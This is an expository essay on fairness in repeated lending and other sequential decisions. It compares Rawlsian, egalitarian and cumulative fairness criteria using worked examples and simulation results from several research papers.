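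## Raising the worse-off group instead of equalising

An institution can often satisfy an equality rule by making the better-off group worse off. Some researchers therefore look for the policy under which the worse-off group does best, whatever gap remains. This aim favours different policies than an equality rule does, and over several rounds it can reduce the institution's reward by less.

### Maximising the disadvantaged group's gain

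Having shown that parity rules can lower a disadvantaged group's scores, Liu and colleagues proposed that the bank maximise that group's average score change directly. The bank first works out its highest possible profit, U_max, and sets a limit δ on how much of it to give up. It then solves

maximise Δμ_A subject to U_max − U ≤ δ

The best policy is a threshold policy. It lends to group A at the rate where the outcome curve peaks or at the highest rate that keeps the bank's losses on the extra loans within δ, whichever is lower.

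In the five-tier group used earlier, with A at 18% of the population, the bank's highest profit is 0.346 per head and the outcome curve peaks at a lending rate of 40%.

| Share of profit the bank will give up | Highest rate it can afford | Rate it chooses | Group A's average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | +10.5 |
| 2% | 28% | 28% | +11.1 |
| 5.2% | 40% | 40% | +12.0 |
| 10% | 49% | 40% | +12.0 |

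A bank willing to lose 10% of its profit lends to 40% of group A, because further loans would lower the group's average. Demographic parity had raised that share to 80% and lowered the average by 3.0 points. Group B's loans do not change, so the bank cannot comply by cutting them.

How well the policy works depends on how accurately the bank estimates a loan's effect on the borrower. Suppose a default lowers a score by 200 points, but the bank believes it lowers it by 150. Loans to the second tier then lower scores by 7.5 points on average. The bank gives up 5.2% of its profit, and group A gains 8.0 points instead of the 9.5 it would gain under profit maximisation. Liu and colleagues leave strategies that withstand such errors to future work.

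### Separate costs for the institution and the applicant

The 2018 proposal fixes in advance which group to help and limits how much the bank gives up. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues instead use separate cost tables for the institution and the applicant, with a weight that trades one against the other. They consider two tables for each. Here D is what a default costs the institution, R is its profit on a repayment, and M is what it loses by missing a good borrower.

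| | Refused, would default | Refused, would repay | Accepted, defaults | Accepted, repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution, selective costs | 0 | 0 | D | −R |
| Institution, accuracy costs | 0 | M | D | 0 |
| Applicant, rejection costs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant, wrongful-refusal costs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Selective costs are ordinary profit and loss, and suit a lender that never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Accuracy costs penalise both lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid. The break-even point is D/(D + R) under selective costs and D/(D + M) under accuracy costs.

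Averaging the applicant's costs over a group gives the group's burden, which under rejection costs is simply its refusal rate. Two measures then turn the burdens of groups A and B into a single number:

- egalitarian unfairness = |burden of A − burden of B|
- Rawlsian unfairness = the larger of the two burdens

The name refers to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society should be judged by how its least advantaged members fare. When every rejection counts as a cost, the egalitarian measure is demographic parity. When only wrongful refusals count, it is a variant of equality of opportunity that compares the wrongly refused as a share of the whole group instead of as a share of the members who would have repaid.

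The institution minimises

(1 − λ) × its own average cost + λ × unfairness

where λ, the fairness weight, runs from 0 (profit alone) to 1 (fairness alone). The choice of measure matters a good deal. Suppose the five-tier group A makes up 60% of the population, and group B, four fifths of whom repay with probability 0.9, makes up the rest. With rejection costs and a weight of 0.25, the bank's best policies are as follows.

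| | Lending rate in A | Lending rate in B | Bank's profit per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 20% | 80% | 0.22 |
| Egalitarian measure | 20% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Rawlsian measure | 40% | 80% | 0.16 |

Under the egalitarian measure, the bank levels down because refusing good borrowers in B is the cheapest way to close the gap. Refusing them does not improve the Rawlsian measure, so under that measure the bank spends its money on A. Valdrighi and colleagues prove for their model that increasing the weight on the Rawlsian measure never lowers either group's acceptance rate, while increasing the weight on the egalitarian measure never lowers the disadvantaged group's rate and never raises the other group's.

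### When a small weight is worse for both sides

Varying the weight produces a set of Pareto-optimal policies, which can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Stakeholders would choose among them using today's data, but the chosen policy then changes the applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues examine what happens when the same people apply again under the same policy. If a policy with a higher weight then does better on either the institution's cost or fairness, and no worse on the other, the lower weight was a poor choice for everybody.

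In the model, a repayment raises the score, a default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged or lowers it. The new score determines the new probability of repaying.

A small positive weight lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group and leaves the other group's threshold unchanged. The bank begins lending to disadvantaged applicants just below its break-even point.

**Cheaper applicants.** Take D = 5 and R = 1, so that the break-even point is 5/6, or 0.833. A loan to someone exactly at that point costs the bank nothing on average. If a repayment raises her probability to 0.90, the next loan to her earns 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.40. She repays the first loan five times in six, so accepting her is worth 0.33 to the bank in the next round. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Had the bank refused her at the start, it would refuse her again and earn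 nothing. In general, under selective costs, the gain is

D × (probability of repaying after one repayment − break-even point)

which is positive whenever a repayment raises the probability at all.

Lending to more of a group does not reduce fairness, because it never raises the group's refusal rate in the next round. A refused applicant's score cannot rise, so she is refused again. An accepted applicant who repays stays above the threshold. One who defaults may fall below it, but she would also have been below it without the loan.

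Together, the steps show that there is a positive threshold below which every weight, including zero, is worse than some larger weight, because it gives the bank a higher cost and the worse-off group no lower a burden. The theorem does not give the size of this threshold, which may be very small.

The comparison also counts only the second round. Just below the break-even point, this doesn't change the conclusion, because the first-round loss is tiny compared with the later gain. It does matter further down. For example, a borrower who repays with probability 0.75, rising to 0.85 after a repayment, costs the bank 0.50 on the first loan and earns it 0.075 in the next round. The comparison counts this as a gain, but over both rounds the bank loses 0.425 and would need many more rounds of business with her to recover it.

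The egalitarian measure needs two more conditions. The bank's gain on the disadvantaged group must exceed its loss on the better-off group, because raising the better-off group's threshold turns away people who would have become better customers. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the other one after the scores change, since the gap would then open in the opposite direction.

### The FICO experiments

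Valdrighi and colleagues tested the theorem on the FICO data that Liu and colleagues had used, with Black applicants making up 12% of the simulated population and white applicants 88%. They drew 500,000 applicants, found the best policy for each of 200 weights, and applied each policy once to see how scores changed. The proof requires repayment rates to rise with the score, but in the data they do not always do so. The researchers left the data unchanged to see whether the result would still hold.

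With D = 5 and R = 1, the profit-maximising bank accepts Black applicants with scores above about 655. An applicant loses 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal. The table shows the results under the Rawlsian measure as the reward for repayment increases.

| Points for a repayment | Weights that a larger weight beats | Threshold for Black applicants at the end of that range | Repayment probability at which a loan starts to raise the score |
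|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below 0.09 | 620 | 0.80 |
| 75 | below 0.19 | 580 | 0.67 |
| 150 | below 0.27 | 550 | 0.50 |

The threshold for white applicants stays at about 600 throughout. So the more a loan can do for a borrower, the more weight the bank should put on fairness, even if it cares only about its own second-round result. Valdrighi and colleagues rescaled both objectives to a common range before combining them, so the weights don't measure how much money one fewer refusal is worth.

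The egalitarian measure failed the extra test. With 75 points for a repayment, the bank raised the white threshold from about 600 to 700 as the weight approached 0.4. White applicants are the large majority, so the bank lost more by lending to fewer of them than it gained from Black borrowers, and its second-round cost was lowest at a weight of zero. Under the Rawlsian measure, the same bank's cost fell as the weight rose from 0 to about 0.2.

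These experiments measure refusals and the bank's losses, so they do not establish that the extra borrowers' scores rose. In the first row of the table, a loan raises scores on average only for people who repay with probability above 0.80. The bank breaks even at 0.833, so only people in the narrow band from 0.80 to 0.833 gain from a loan on which the bank expects to lose money. Loans look better under the assumed penalty for refusal. If a refusal takes away 50 points, a loan is the better option for anyone who repays with probability above 0.53 in the first row and 0.33 in the last.

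The profit-maximising bank also sets different thresholds by race, 655 for Black applicants and about 600 for white ones, because Black people in the data repay less often than white people with the same scores. Where the law requires a single threshold, a bank could not use this baseline or the fairer policies.

### Gains that come from harming applicants

A fall in the institution's cost is not evidence that borrowers are better off. Valdrighi and colleagues show this with an extreme case in which scores never rise and a default lowers a score by 150 points. Both kinds of mistake cost the bank 1 or, under selective costs, a default costs it 1 and a repayment earns it 1. The bank then breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.5, so any extra borrowers it accepts for the sake of fairness are more likely to default than to repay.

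As the fairness weight rose, Black applicants' average probability of repaying fell. Under selective costs, no fairness weight above zero gave the bank a better result than a weight of zero. Under accuracy costs, some did, so small weights appeared to be worse for both sides than larger ones.

This follows from the cost table. If M equals R, the accuracy cost is the selective cost plus M for every applicant who would repay, whether or not the bank accepts her. The number of such applicants is fixed in today's data, so the two costs lead to the same policies. In the next round, this added amount shrinks if fewer people can repay. Suppose 100 people each repay with probability 0.5. If the bank refuses them all twice, it wrongly refuses 50 in the second round. If it lends to them in the first round and the 50 who default drop to a probability of 0.2, it will wrongly refuse only 10 of those in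 the second and make 25 mistakes among the other 50. Its mistakes fall from 50 to 35 only because the defaulters have become less likely to repay, but an institution that judges its policy by accuracy will count this as an improvement. If refusals lower people's chances of repaying, the same arithmetic favours refusing them.

The applicant's reward has a similar flaw when it counts only wrongful refusals. Suppose an employer considers 100 candidates, each with a 0.6 chance of doing the job well. A year without work lowers that chance to 0.2, while a bad year in the job lowers it only to 0.55, just below the employer's threshold.

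| | Wrongly refused next year | Able to do the job next year |
|---|---|---|
| Employer refuses all 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Employer hires all 100 | 22 | 58 |

By this measure, refusing everyone is the fairer policy, because it leaves so few qualified people that the employer can wrongly refuse hardly any. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if a refusal lowers the score no more than a default does. Another remedy is to count every refusal as a burden, provided that refusing someone who would fail counts at least as much as refusing someone who would succeed. The problem is more likely in hiring, where long unemployment can do more harm than a bad year in work, than in lending, where a default usually does more damage than a refusal.

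### When helping the worst-off raises the average

These results concern one round of changes. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) studies an unlimited number of rounds, with a planner who can help only some people in each period. In its model, people gain on average when they get help and lose on average when they don't. People who are better off gain more from help and lose less without it. The Rawlsian rule helps those with the lowest welfare, while the utilitarian rule helps those for whom help makes the largest immediate difference.

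Whether the Rawlsian rule produces higher average growth depends on how many people the planner can help. If M of N people get help in each period, the two relevant conditions are

- survival: M × smallest gain > (N − M) × largest loss
- ruin: M × largest gain < (N − M) × smallest loss

Wu and colleagues prove that the Rawlsian rule does at least as well as the utilitarian rule under survival, and that the reverse holds under ruin. In a hypothetical population of 20, gains range from 6 for the poorest to 10 for the richest, and losses from 3 for the poorest to 1 for the richest.

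| People helped per period | Condition | Average growth, Rawlsian rule | Average growth, utilitarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruin | −2.55 | −2.35 |
| 2 to 6 | Neither | Not covered | Not covered |
| 8 | Survival | +3.4 | +2.2 |

With eight places, the utilitarian rule ends up helping the same eight people permanently. They gain 10 each per period, while the other twelve fall to the lowest level and lose 3 each. The Rawlsian rule raises everyone to a level where a person gains 10 with help and loses only 1 without it. One place is too few to raise everyone, and spreading the help wastes it on the people who gain least from it.

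The result supports Rawls less than it first appears to. The utilitarian rule in the theorem looks only one step ahead, so the comparison is partly between patience and impatience. A utilitarian who cared about the long run could adopt the Rawlsian rule as a means. Wu and colleagues also prove that choosing people at random gives the same long-run growth as helping the worst-off, though it takes longer to get there, so the harm comes from permanent neglect. In the simulations, the rules tie if everyone loses the same amount without help, and the utilitarian rules do better if the better-off lose more.

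Wu and colleagues simulated the process using US household incomes from a Census Bureau survey. The utilitarian rules did better for the first few hundred periods, which would be decades if a period were a month, and then the Rawlsian rules overtook them. In the main run the planner helped one of 206 simulated individuals at a time, so survival required the gain from help to be more than 205 times the largest loss from going without it. Few social programmes that can reach so few people come close to that ratio.

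Wu and colleagues give the example of a system Austria introduced in 2020, which predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work and gave the most support to those with intermediate chances. They see this as part of a shift from a Rawlsian towards a utilitarian approach, which a short evaluation would tend to favour.

The theorem has to be changed before it applies to lending. In this model, help always raises a person's welfare on average, but a loan to someone unlikely to repay lowers her score. A bank that lent to its lowest scorers first would cause the harm that Liu and colleagues described. In lending, the worse-off therefore have to be defined as a group rather than as individuals, and the bank still lends to the strongest applicants in that group first.

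### Between the average and the minimum

In *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) give each group its own reward function in the MDP. A welfare function then combines the groups' cumulative rewards into one number for the policy to maximise. They think society, not the algorithm's designers, should choose the welfare function. Unlike Valdrighi and colleagues, they call the minimum "egalitarian" welfare, although it is the Rawlsian measure. The table compares three invented policies.

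| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

Someone who wants the smallest gap chooses policy 3, although both groups do better under policy 2. The average favours policy 1. The minimum and the geometric mean both favour policy 2. All three welfare functions belong to one family, the power means:

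W_p = [(v₁^p + v₂^p + … + v_g^p)/g]^(1/p)

Here v₁ to v_g are the groups' cumulative rewards. Setting p = 1 gives their average, letting p approach 0 gives their geometric mean, and letting p go to minus infinity gives their minimum. Intermediate values of p correspond to prioritarianism, the view that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is.

Cousins and colleagues object that maximising the minimum reward can lead to serving only a group that is difficult or impossible to satisfy, at everyone else's expense. If B's reward could rise from 0.40 to 0.41 only by cutting A's from 0.90 to 0.41, the cut would raise the minimum but lower a prioritarian measure such as the geometric mean. The objection has a long history, and *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) cites John Harsanyi's 1975 criticism that Rawls's theory is unsuitable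 as a basis for morality.

A bank can maximise the lowest cumulative reward of any group by adapting the linear program for equal cumulative rewards. The new program adds a variable t, requires each group's cumulative reward to be at least t, sets a floor under the bank's profit, and maximises t. It always has a solution, since the profit-maximising policy meets the floor, whereas exact equality may be impossible. In the two-score example with 90% of people in group B, exact parity led the bank to lend to nobody. If the bank instead maximises the minimum and gives up at most 10% of its profit, A keeps all its loans, B's cumulative reward rises slightly, from 0 to about 0.06, and only the bank is worse off.

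Policies that maximise welfare can look odd from any single group's point of view. Cousins and colleagues describe a choice between an action worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other, the reverse, and a compromise worth 2/3 to each. The compromise gives the highest minimum, but neither group would choose it for itself. If the institution learned by letting the groups take turns choosing, it would probably never try the compromise often enough to find out its value.

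Without the compromise, the best policy chooses at random which group to favour, with probabilities that depend on the rewards each group has already received. For example, if one group starts with one extra unit of reward and the discount factor is 0.9, the best fixed policy favours the other group with probability 0.56 in every later period.

Cousins and colleagues apply the welfare function to each group's expected reward. A bank could then toss a coin once, at the start, and lend only to the winning group from then on. Each group would expect half the loans, so the minimum would be 0.5, but one group would get nothing. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead applies the welfare function to the rewards that people actually receive. The best action then depends on who has already received what, which the current state doesn't record. Adding each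 party's rewards so far to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but a much larger one.

### The egalitarian reply

An egalitarian can accept all of this and still object that the gap matters. Under the proposal of Liu and colleagues, group A's average score rose by 12.0 points in the example and group B's by 42.0, so the gap grew by 30 points under a policy meant to help A. Landlords and employers may use scores to rank applicants, and a member of A whose score has risen by 12 points can still fall behind in the ranking. A would have little to complain about if scores only measured how well people were doing.

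When an employer has a fixed number of vacancies, it can hire more people from one group only by hiring fewer from the other. Suppose 100 members of each group apply for 40 vacancies, and the employer would otherwise choose 30 from A and 10 from B. The lowest possible refusal rate for the worse-off group is 80%, with 20 hires from each, which is also demographic parity. The Rawlsian and egalitarian aims therefore coincide, and the guarantee that no group's acceptance rate falls no longer holds. The case for preferring the Rawlsian aim is therefore strongest in lending, where a loan to one applicant need not prevent a loan to another.

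A regulator could pursue equality without levelling down by limiting the gap and also forbidding the institution to treat any group worse than it would have without the rule. In the two-score example with B at 90%, requiring both exact parity and this floor would force the bank to lend to everyone, at a loss of 0.08 per head. Somebody would have to cover that loss, or the regulator would have to tolerate a gap.

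Equality reduces an institution's profit less when the institution has time to reach it. Rateike and colleagues added up profit and unfairness over 200 rounds of simulated lending. A lender that maximised each round's profit earned the most and stayed highly unfair. Lenders penalised for unfairness in every round lost money overall. The policy designed to reach long-run equality of opportunity made a profit and accumulated very little unfairness.

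## Equality at each decision or equality over time

A lender that reaches equality between groups after many rounds may treat them unequally along the way, and researchers disagree about how much of that to allow. Across groups, a bank can equalise approval rates among today's applicants, approval rates in every round, what each person receives over the years, or the share of applications it approves across all rounds. These requirements are the same when there is only one round, but they can conflict over several. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) note in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* that fairness methods built for single decisions may not produce fairness in the long term.

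### Equal rates that add up to unequal ones

Suppose a bank receives 200 applications from each of two groups over two years. Credit is tight in the first year, so the bank approves 20% of applicants in both groups. In the second year it approves 80%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, applications | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Group A, approvals | 20 | 80 | 100 (50%) |
| Group B, applications | 20 | 180 | 200 |
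| Group B, approvals | 4 | 144 | 148 (74%) |

The bank satisfies demographic parity each year, yet over the two years it approves 50% of A's applications and 74% of B's, because most of B's members applied in the year with the higher approval rate. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

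If r_t is the common approval rate in year t, and w_A,t and w_B,t are the shares of each group's applications that arrive in that year, the gap in overall rates is

Σ_t (w_A,t − w_B,t) × r_t

In the example, the gap is (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.2 + (0.5 − 0.9) × 0.8 = −0.24. It disappears if the bank's approval rate stays constant or if the groups spread their applications over the years in the same way.

The bank could instead equalise the overall rates at 50% by approving only 53% of B's applicants in the second year. Two people who applied in the same week would then have different chances, 80% and 53%, because of what happened to other members of their groups a year earlier. Whether the 24-point gap in overall rates is unfair enough to justify this depends on why the groups applied when they did. If the timing was chance, I see little to object to in the gap. If A's members applied in the tight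 year because they could not wait, comparing approval rates within each year misses a real disadvantage.

The paradox also appears in simulations of lending. *Fairness is not Static* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) uses Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a set of software components for simulating the long-run effects of automated decisions. Its lending simulation repeats over many rounds the kind of score changes that Liu and colleagues studied for one round. One lender maximises profit, while another keeps the approval rate among applicants who would repay equal across groups at every step. Over the whole run, the second lender's rates still differ between groups because the applicant pool changes as it lends.

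That lender also made many more loans to the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximiser did, but it left a wider gap in credit scores. It sometimes applied a lower threshold to the disadvantaged group, and the extra defaults pulled the group's scores down. These toy simulations show that giving a group more loans can conflict with improving its scores, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens at actual banks.

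### Supply and demand

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, make the overall rate the thing to equalise. They first released the work in 2023 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024. They call their criterion Equal Long-term Benefit Rate. In every round the model records two numbers for each group. Supply is what the group received, and demand is what it could have claimed. A group's long-term benefit rate is

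(discounted sum of supply) / (discounted sum of demand)

and the policy's bias is the difference between the highest and lowest rates of any groups. For demographic parity, supply is the number of approvals and demand the number of applications. For equality of opportunity, supply is the number of approved people who would repay, and demand is the number of applicants who would repay.

Xu and colleagues add up each group's totals over all rounds before dividing to get its rate. Calculating a rate in each round and then adding up the differences between groups can create strange incentives. In their example, one blue applicant and 100 red applicants arrive in the first round, and the bank refuses them all. In the second round, 100 blue applicants and one red applicant arrive, and the bank approves them all. The two groups have equal rates in each round, so the differences add up to zero, even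 though the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and one of 101 red applicants.

If the bank instead gives the one red approval to somebody in the first round, red applicants still get one loan out of 101 applications, but the sum of the differences rises from 0 to 0.99. A bank that tries to keep the sum small therefore has a reason to save its approval for the round with one red applicant, where it raises red's approval rate by 100 points, rather than use it in the round with 100, where it raises the rate by one point. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination, because members of the same group count for more or less depending on when they apply.

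Xu and colleagues list the cumulative constraint of Wen and colleagues among the measures with this flaw. For demographic parity that seems too harsh. In the loan model of Wen and colleagues, the same individuals face a decision in every period, so a group with N members always has N applicants. If the approval rate in period t is r_t, the long-term benefit rate is then

(Σ_t γ^t N r_t) / (Σ_t γ^t N) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t r_t

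which is exactly the cumulative individual reward when an offer counts as 1. The two measures diverge only when the number of applicants changes. That does happen in real markets, so the criticism matters for anyone who takes the constraint out of the model and applies it to a bank's yearly approval rates.

For equality of opportunity, the two measures differ even when everyone applies in every round. Wen and colleagues determine who is qualified once, at the start, while Xu and colleagues count the people who are qualified in each round. Take two groups of 100 people over two rounds, ignoring discounting. In group A, the same 60 people are qualified throughout. In group B, 20 are qualified at the start and another 40 become qualified before the second round. The bank works from old records, so in both rounds it approves only those who were qualified at the start.

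| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals of qualified people, both rounds | 120 | 40 |
| Approval rate, counting those qualified at the start | 120 of 120 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Approval rate, counting those qualified in each round | 120 of 120 (100%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

The bank meets Wen and colleagues' constraint while refusing all 40 people who have improved. Conversely, if some of B's original 20 lose the ability to repay, their later loans still count in B's favour under the definition fixed at the start, but not under the other definition.

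### When fewer applications look like fairer treatment

The ratio of supply to demand can rise because demand falls. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is based only on this ratio and ignores the level of demand, which could become too small when demand is the number of qualified applicants. They show that adding a term to the objective can keep demand within bounds.

In lending, the denominator of the overall approval rate can fall because people stop applying. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates applicants who leave the market after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how the lender treats their peers. Suppose 100 members of a group apply and the bank approves 50. If all 100 apply again and the bank approves the same 50, the overall rate is 100 out of 200, or 50%. If the 50 refused people give up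 and the bank approves the other 50 again, the rate is 100 out of 150, or 67%, a gain of 17 points that comes only from discouraging applicants. A measure that averages over all members of the group, whether or not they apply, gives 50% in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it where a bank can identify the members.

The same problem appears in the training method that Xu and colleagues propose. A ratio of two sums is not a sum of rewards, so the Bellman equation does not apply to it. They get around this by calculating how a small change in supply (approvals) or demand (applications) would change the ratio. If a group has 100 applications and 50 approvals, one more approval raises its rate by about 0.01, and one more application lowers it by about 0.005. When the bank needs to raise that group's rate, the learning algorithm can add these amounts as rewards and penalties. It then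 penalises any step that brings in another applicant whom the bank will refuse.

A simpler method works for a small model with known transition probabilities. For a fixed target rate c, the requirement that each group's supply equal c times its demand is linear in the discounted frequencies, so a bank can solve the earlier linear program for many values of c and keep the most profitable solution. If the bank allows a tolerance, it requires every group's rate to lie between c and c plus the tolerance, and this constraint is also linear.

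Xu and colleagues tested their training method in the lending simulator of D'Amour and colleagues, with equality of opportunity as the criterion. Their lender earned a high reward and left a gap of 0.02 between the groups' long-term rates, 87.5% smaller than the gap under a lender trained only for profit (which implies a gap of about 0.16 for that lender). Two other lenders trained for fairness had gaps more than four times as large as the 0.02. One considered only the gap one step ahead, and the other reduced each step's reward by a penalty for the gap up to that point. The comparison supports planning over the whole run, at least in a simulator where the lender can train without limit.

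### The case for equality at every step

A cumulative rule lets an institution favour one group now and make up for it later. That is reasonable if the same people come back, since a borrower whom the bank refuses this year and approves next year has at least received something. But few people apply to graduate school every year. If a department admitted 30% of men and 10% of women this year, then 10% of men and 30% of women next year, the totals would be equal, but the women who benefited would not be the women who lost. Somebody would also have to make sure that the department kept its promise in the second year.

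*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* avoids this by requiring parity in each period. For every step h of a fixed number of steps,

Pr(approved at step h | group A) = Pr(approved at step h | group B)

or the same condition among qualified people only. The institution still maximises its total reward over all the steps. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that parity in every round can widen long-run gaps, but the institution in their model cared only about the current round. The stepwise paper keeps the rule and lets the institution look ahead. Its examples are seasonal: mortgage applicants are more numerous in spring and summer, and graduate admissions start in autumn and finish around December.

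Requiring parity at every decision can also do the most harm when borrowers' work is seasonal. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, consist mostly of farmers, who are busy in summer, and ski-resort workers, who are busy in winter, respectively. A loan earns the bank 1 in the borrower's busy season and loses it 1.2 in the slack season. Without the rule, the bank lends to A in summer and B in winter, so each group gets loans in half of all seasons and, ignoring discounting, the cumulative totals are equal. If the bank had to approve both groups at the same rate every season, it would lose 0.2 on each pair of loans, one to each group, so it would lend to nobody.

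Limiting the gap in every period can also cost the bank nothing extra. In the earlier two-score example, where everyone in A starts with a high score and everyone in B with a low one, the bank earned 0.41 per period when the groups' cumulative rewards could differ by at most 0.1. It can earn the same 0.41 while keeping the gap at 0.1 in every period, but only by changing its policy over time. It lends to 90% of B's low scorers in the first period, 82% in the second and 69% in the third, as more of B reach a high score and get loans anyway. The fixed policy from the earlier section, which lends to six in seven low scorers, breaks the per-period limit in the first period, when the gap is 0.14.

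The harm from requiring equality at each decision depends on whether the good times to lend to each group coincide. It affects applicants as well as the bank, since in the seasonal case both groups lose every loan.

An optimal policy is also harder to compute under this rule. The model in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* assumes that the institution sees a person's features but not whether she is qualified, so it must treat qualified and unqualified people with the same features alike. Like a ban on using group membership, this condition multiplies unknown quantities together, which turns the linear program into a quadratically constrained one. No known method solves all such problems quickly, so the researchers used a commercial solver on relaxed versions.

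The 2022 preprint of *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* acknowledges in a footnote that its rule doesn't solve the problem found by Liu and colleagues, which it attributes to a mismatch between the institution's reward and the groups' well-being. Equal approval rates at every step don't remove this mismatch, so a bank can satisfy the constraint and still over-lend to the same group year after year. Rules that equalize the overall rate or cumulative offers have the same limitation, because they also constrain only approvals, and how often approvals are checked doesn't affect whether the loans benefit borrowers.

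### Direct and delayed effects

A rule that applies at each step can act directly on a decision's immediate effect on a person, but it has less control over her situation when she next applies. Lear and Zhang measure the two effects on people's qualifications separately.

The method compares the actual policy with two hypothetical ones. In the first, the bank refuses everyone. In the second, a hybrid, people move from state to state as they do under the actual policy, but the analyst counts each round's gain as if the bank had refused them in that round. The direct effect is the total gain under the actual policy minus the total gain under the hybrid. The delayed effect is the total gain under the hybrid minus the total gain with no loans. The rest of the total gain under the actual policy is what people would gain or lose with no loans.

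In an invented example, a loan adds 20 points to a score, and a refusal takes 10 points from anyone below 510 and leaves other scores unchanged. Two people, one from each group, start at 500. The bank lends to the first in both rounds. It refuses the second in round one and lends to her in round two.

| | Loan, then loan | Refusal, then loan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score over time | 500, 520, 540 | 500, 490, 510 | |
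| Total change | +40 | +10 | 30 |
| Direct effect | +50 | +30 | 20 |
| Delayed effect | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Change with no loans | −20 | −20 | 0 |

For the first person, a loan at 500 is worth 30 points more than a refusal, and a loan at 520 is worth 20 points more, so the direct effect is 50 points. The first loan also lifted her out of the range in which refusals hurt. Refusals at the scores she actually had would have lowered her score by 10 points in total, compared with 20 if the bank had never lent to her. This 10-point difference is the delayed effect, and it accounts for a third of the 30-point gap between the two people.

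Lear and Zhang connect the direct effect to benefit fairness, which Plecko and Bareinboim proposed in 2023. This rule requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. If both groups pass through situations with the same distribution of possible benefits, the rule makes their direct effects equal. Otherwise, it can leave a gap. In the example, a loan is worth 30 points to someone at 500 and 20 to someone at 520, so a group that spends more time at 520 gains less from equal treatment.

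They tested the analysis in the lending simulator of D'Amour and colleagues, with repayment probabilities learned from data on home credit and on loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. They also let credit scores drift up or down for reasons unrelated to the bank. Lenders trained to equalise the groups' gains had smaller gaps in gains than a lender trained for profit and two trained under other fairness penalties. Without the benefit-fairness term, their profits were fairly competitive with those of the other lenders, and adding the term tended to lower them. During training, the direct part of the gap changed much more than the delayed part.

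That last result suggests that training corrects the immediate effects of decisions more easily than their delayed effects, so a rule based only on each step may leave much of the delayed gap in place. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one simulator with a few settings, and the size of the delayed gap depends on the assumed score changes.

Equal gains preserve any starting gap, so Lear and Zhang also offer a version that counts that gap. They add an imaginary earlier period in which both groups have the same distribution of scores, and count the change from those scores to the actual starting scores as a gain or loss. If the average starting scores are 600 and 480, the first group has already gained 120 points more than the second. Equal total gains then require the second group to catch up.

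### What planning ahead added in the loan simulation

The simulation in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* measures what a lender that equalises offers over time achieves by accounting for the effects of its decisions. The loan model has infinitely many states, so Wen and colleagues used their search method instead of the linear program. They compared the resulting policy with three others. The first ignores race and has no fairness constraint. The "optimistic" policy imposes parity assuming that decisions leave the applicant pool unchanged. The "conservative" policy imposes parity assuming that the pool could change in the worst possible way at every step.

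| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind, no fairness constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Parity, ignoring the effects of decisions | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Parity, planning for the effects of decisions | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Parity whatever the applicant pool | 10.00 | 0 |

A gap of 0.42 means the majority's discounted share of periods with a loan offer was 42 percentage points higher than the minority's. Wen and colleagues describe the optimistic policy as unfair, so the tolerance was evidently between 0.10 and 0.14.

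Most of the improvement, from 0.42 to 0.14, came from a parity rule that ignored feedback. Planning for feedback removed a further 0.04 and reduced the bank's reward by 0.01. This is a real gain for a regulator who has set a limit of 0.10, but a small one for a method that needs a full model of how applicants change.

The hand-set numbers make a small difference likely. Every simulated applicant begins with a record of at least seven loans, so one refusal lowers the estimated repayment probability by less than 1.5% of its value, and it takes many refusals in a row before the applicant pool differs much from the one the optimistic policy assumed. With shorter records or a larger penalty, ignoring feedback would probably hurt the results more, but this simulation doesn't show how much more. Wen and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can test the effect of different penalties.

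The reward of exactly 10.00 in the last row is odd. To guarantee exact parity for any pool, a policy must offer loans at the same rate in every state. The average applicant is below the break-even point, so a bank with a uniform rate does best by lending to nobody and earning nothing.

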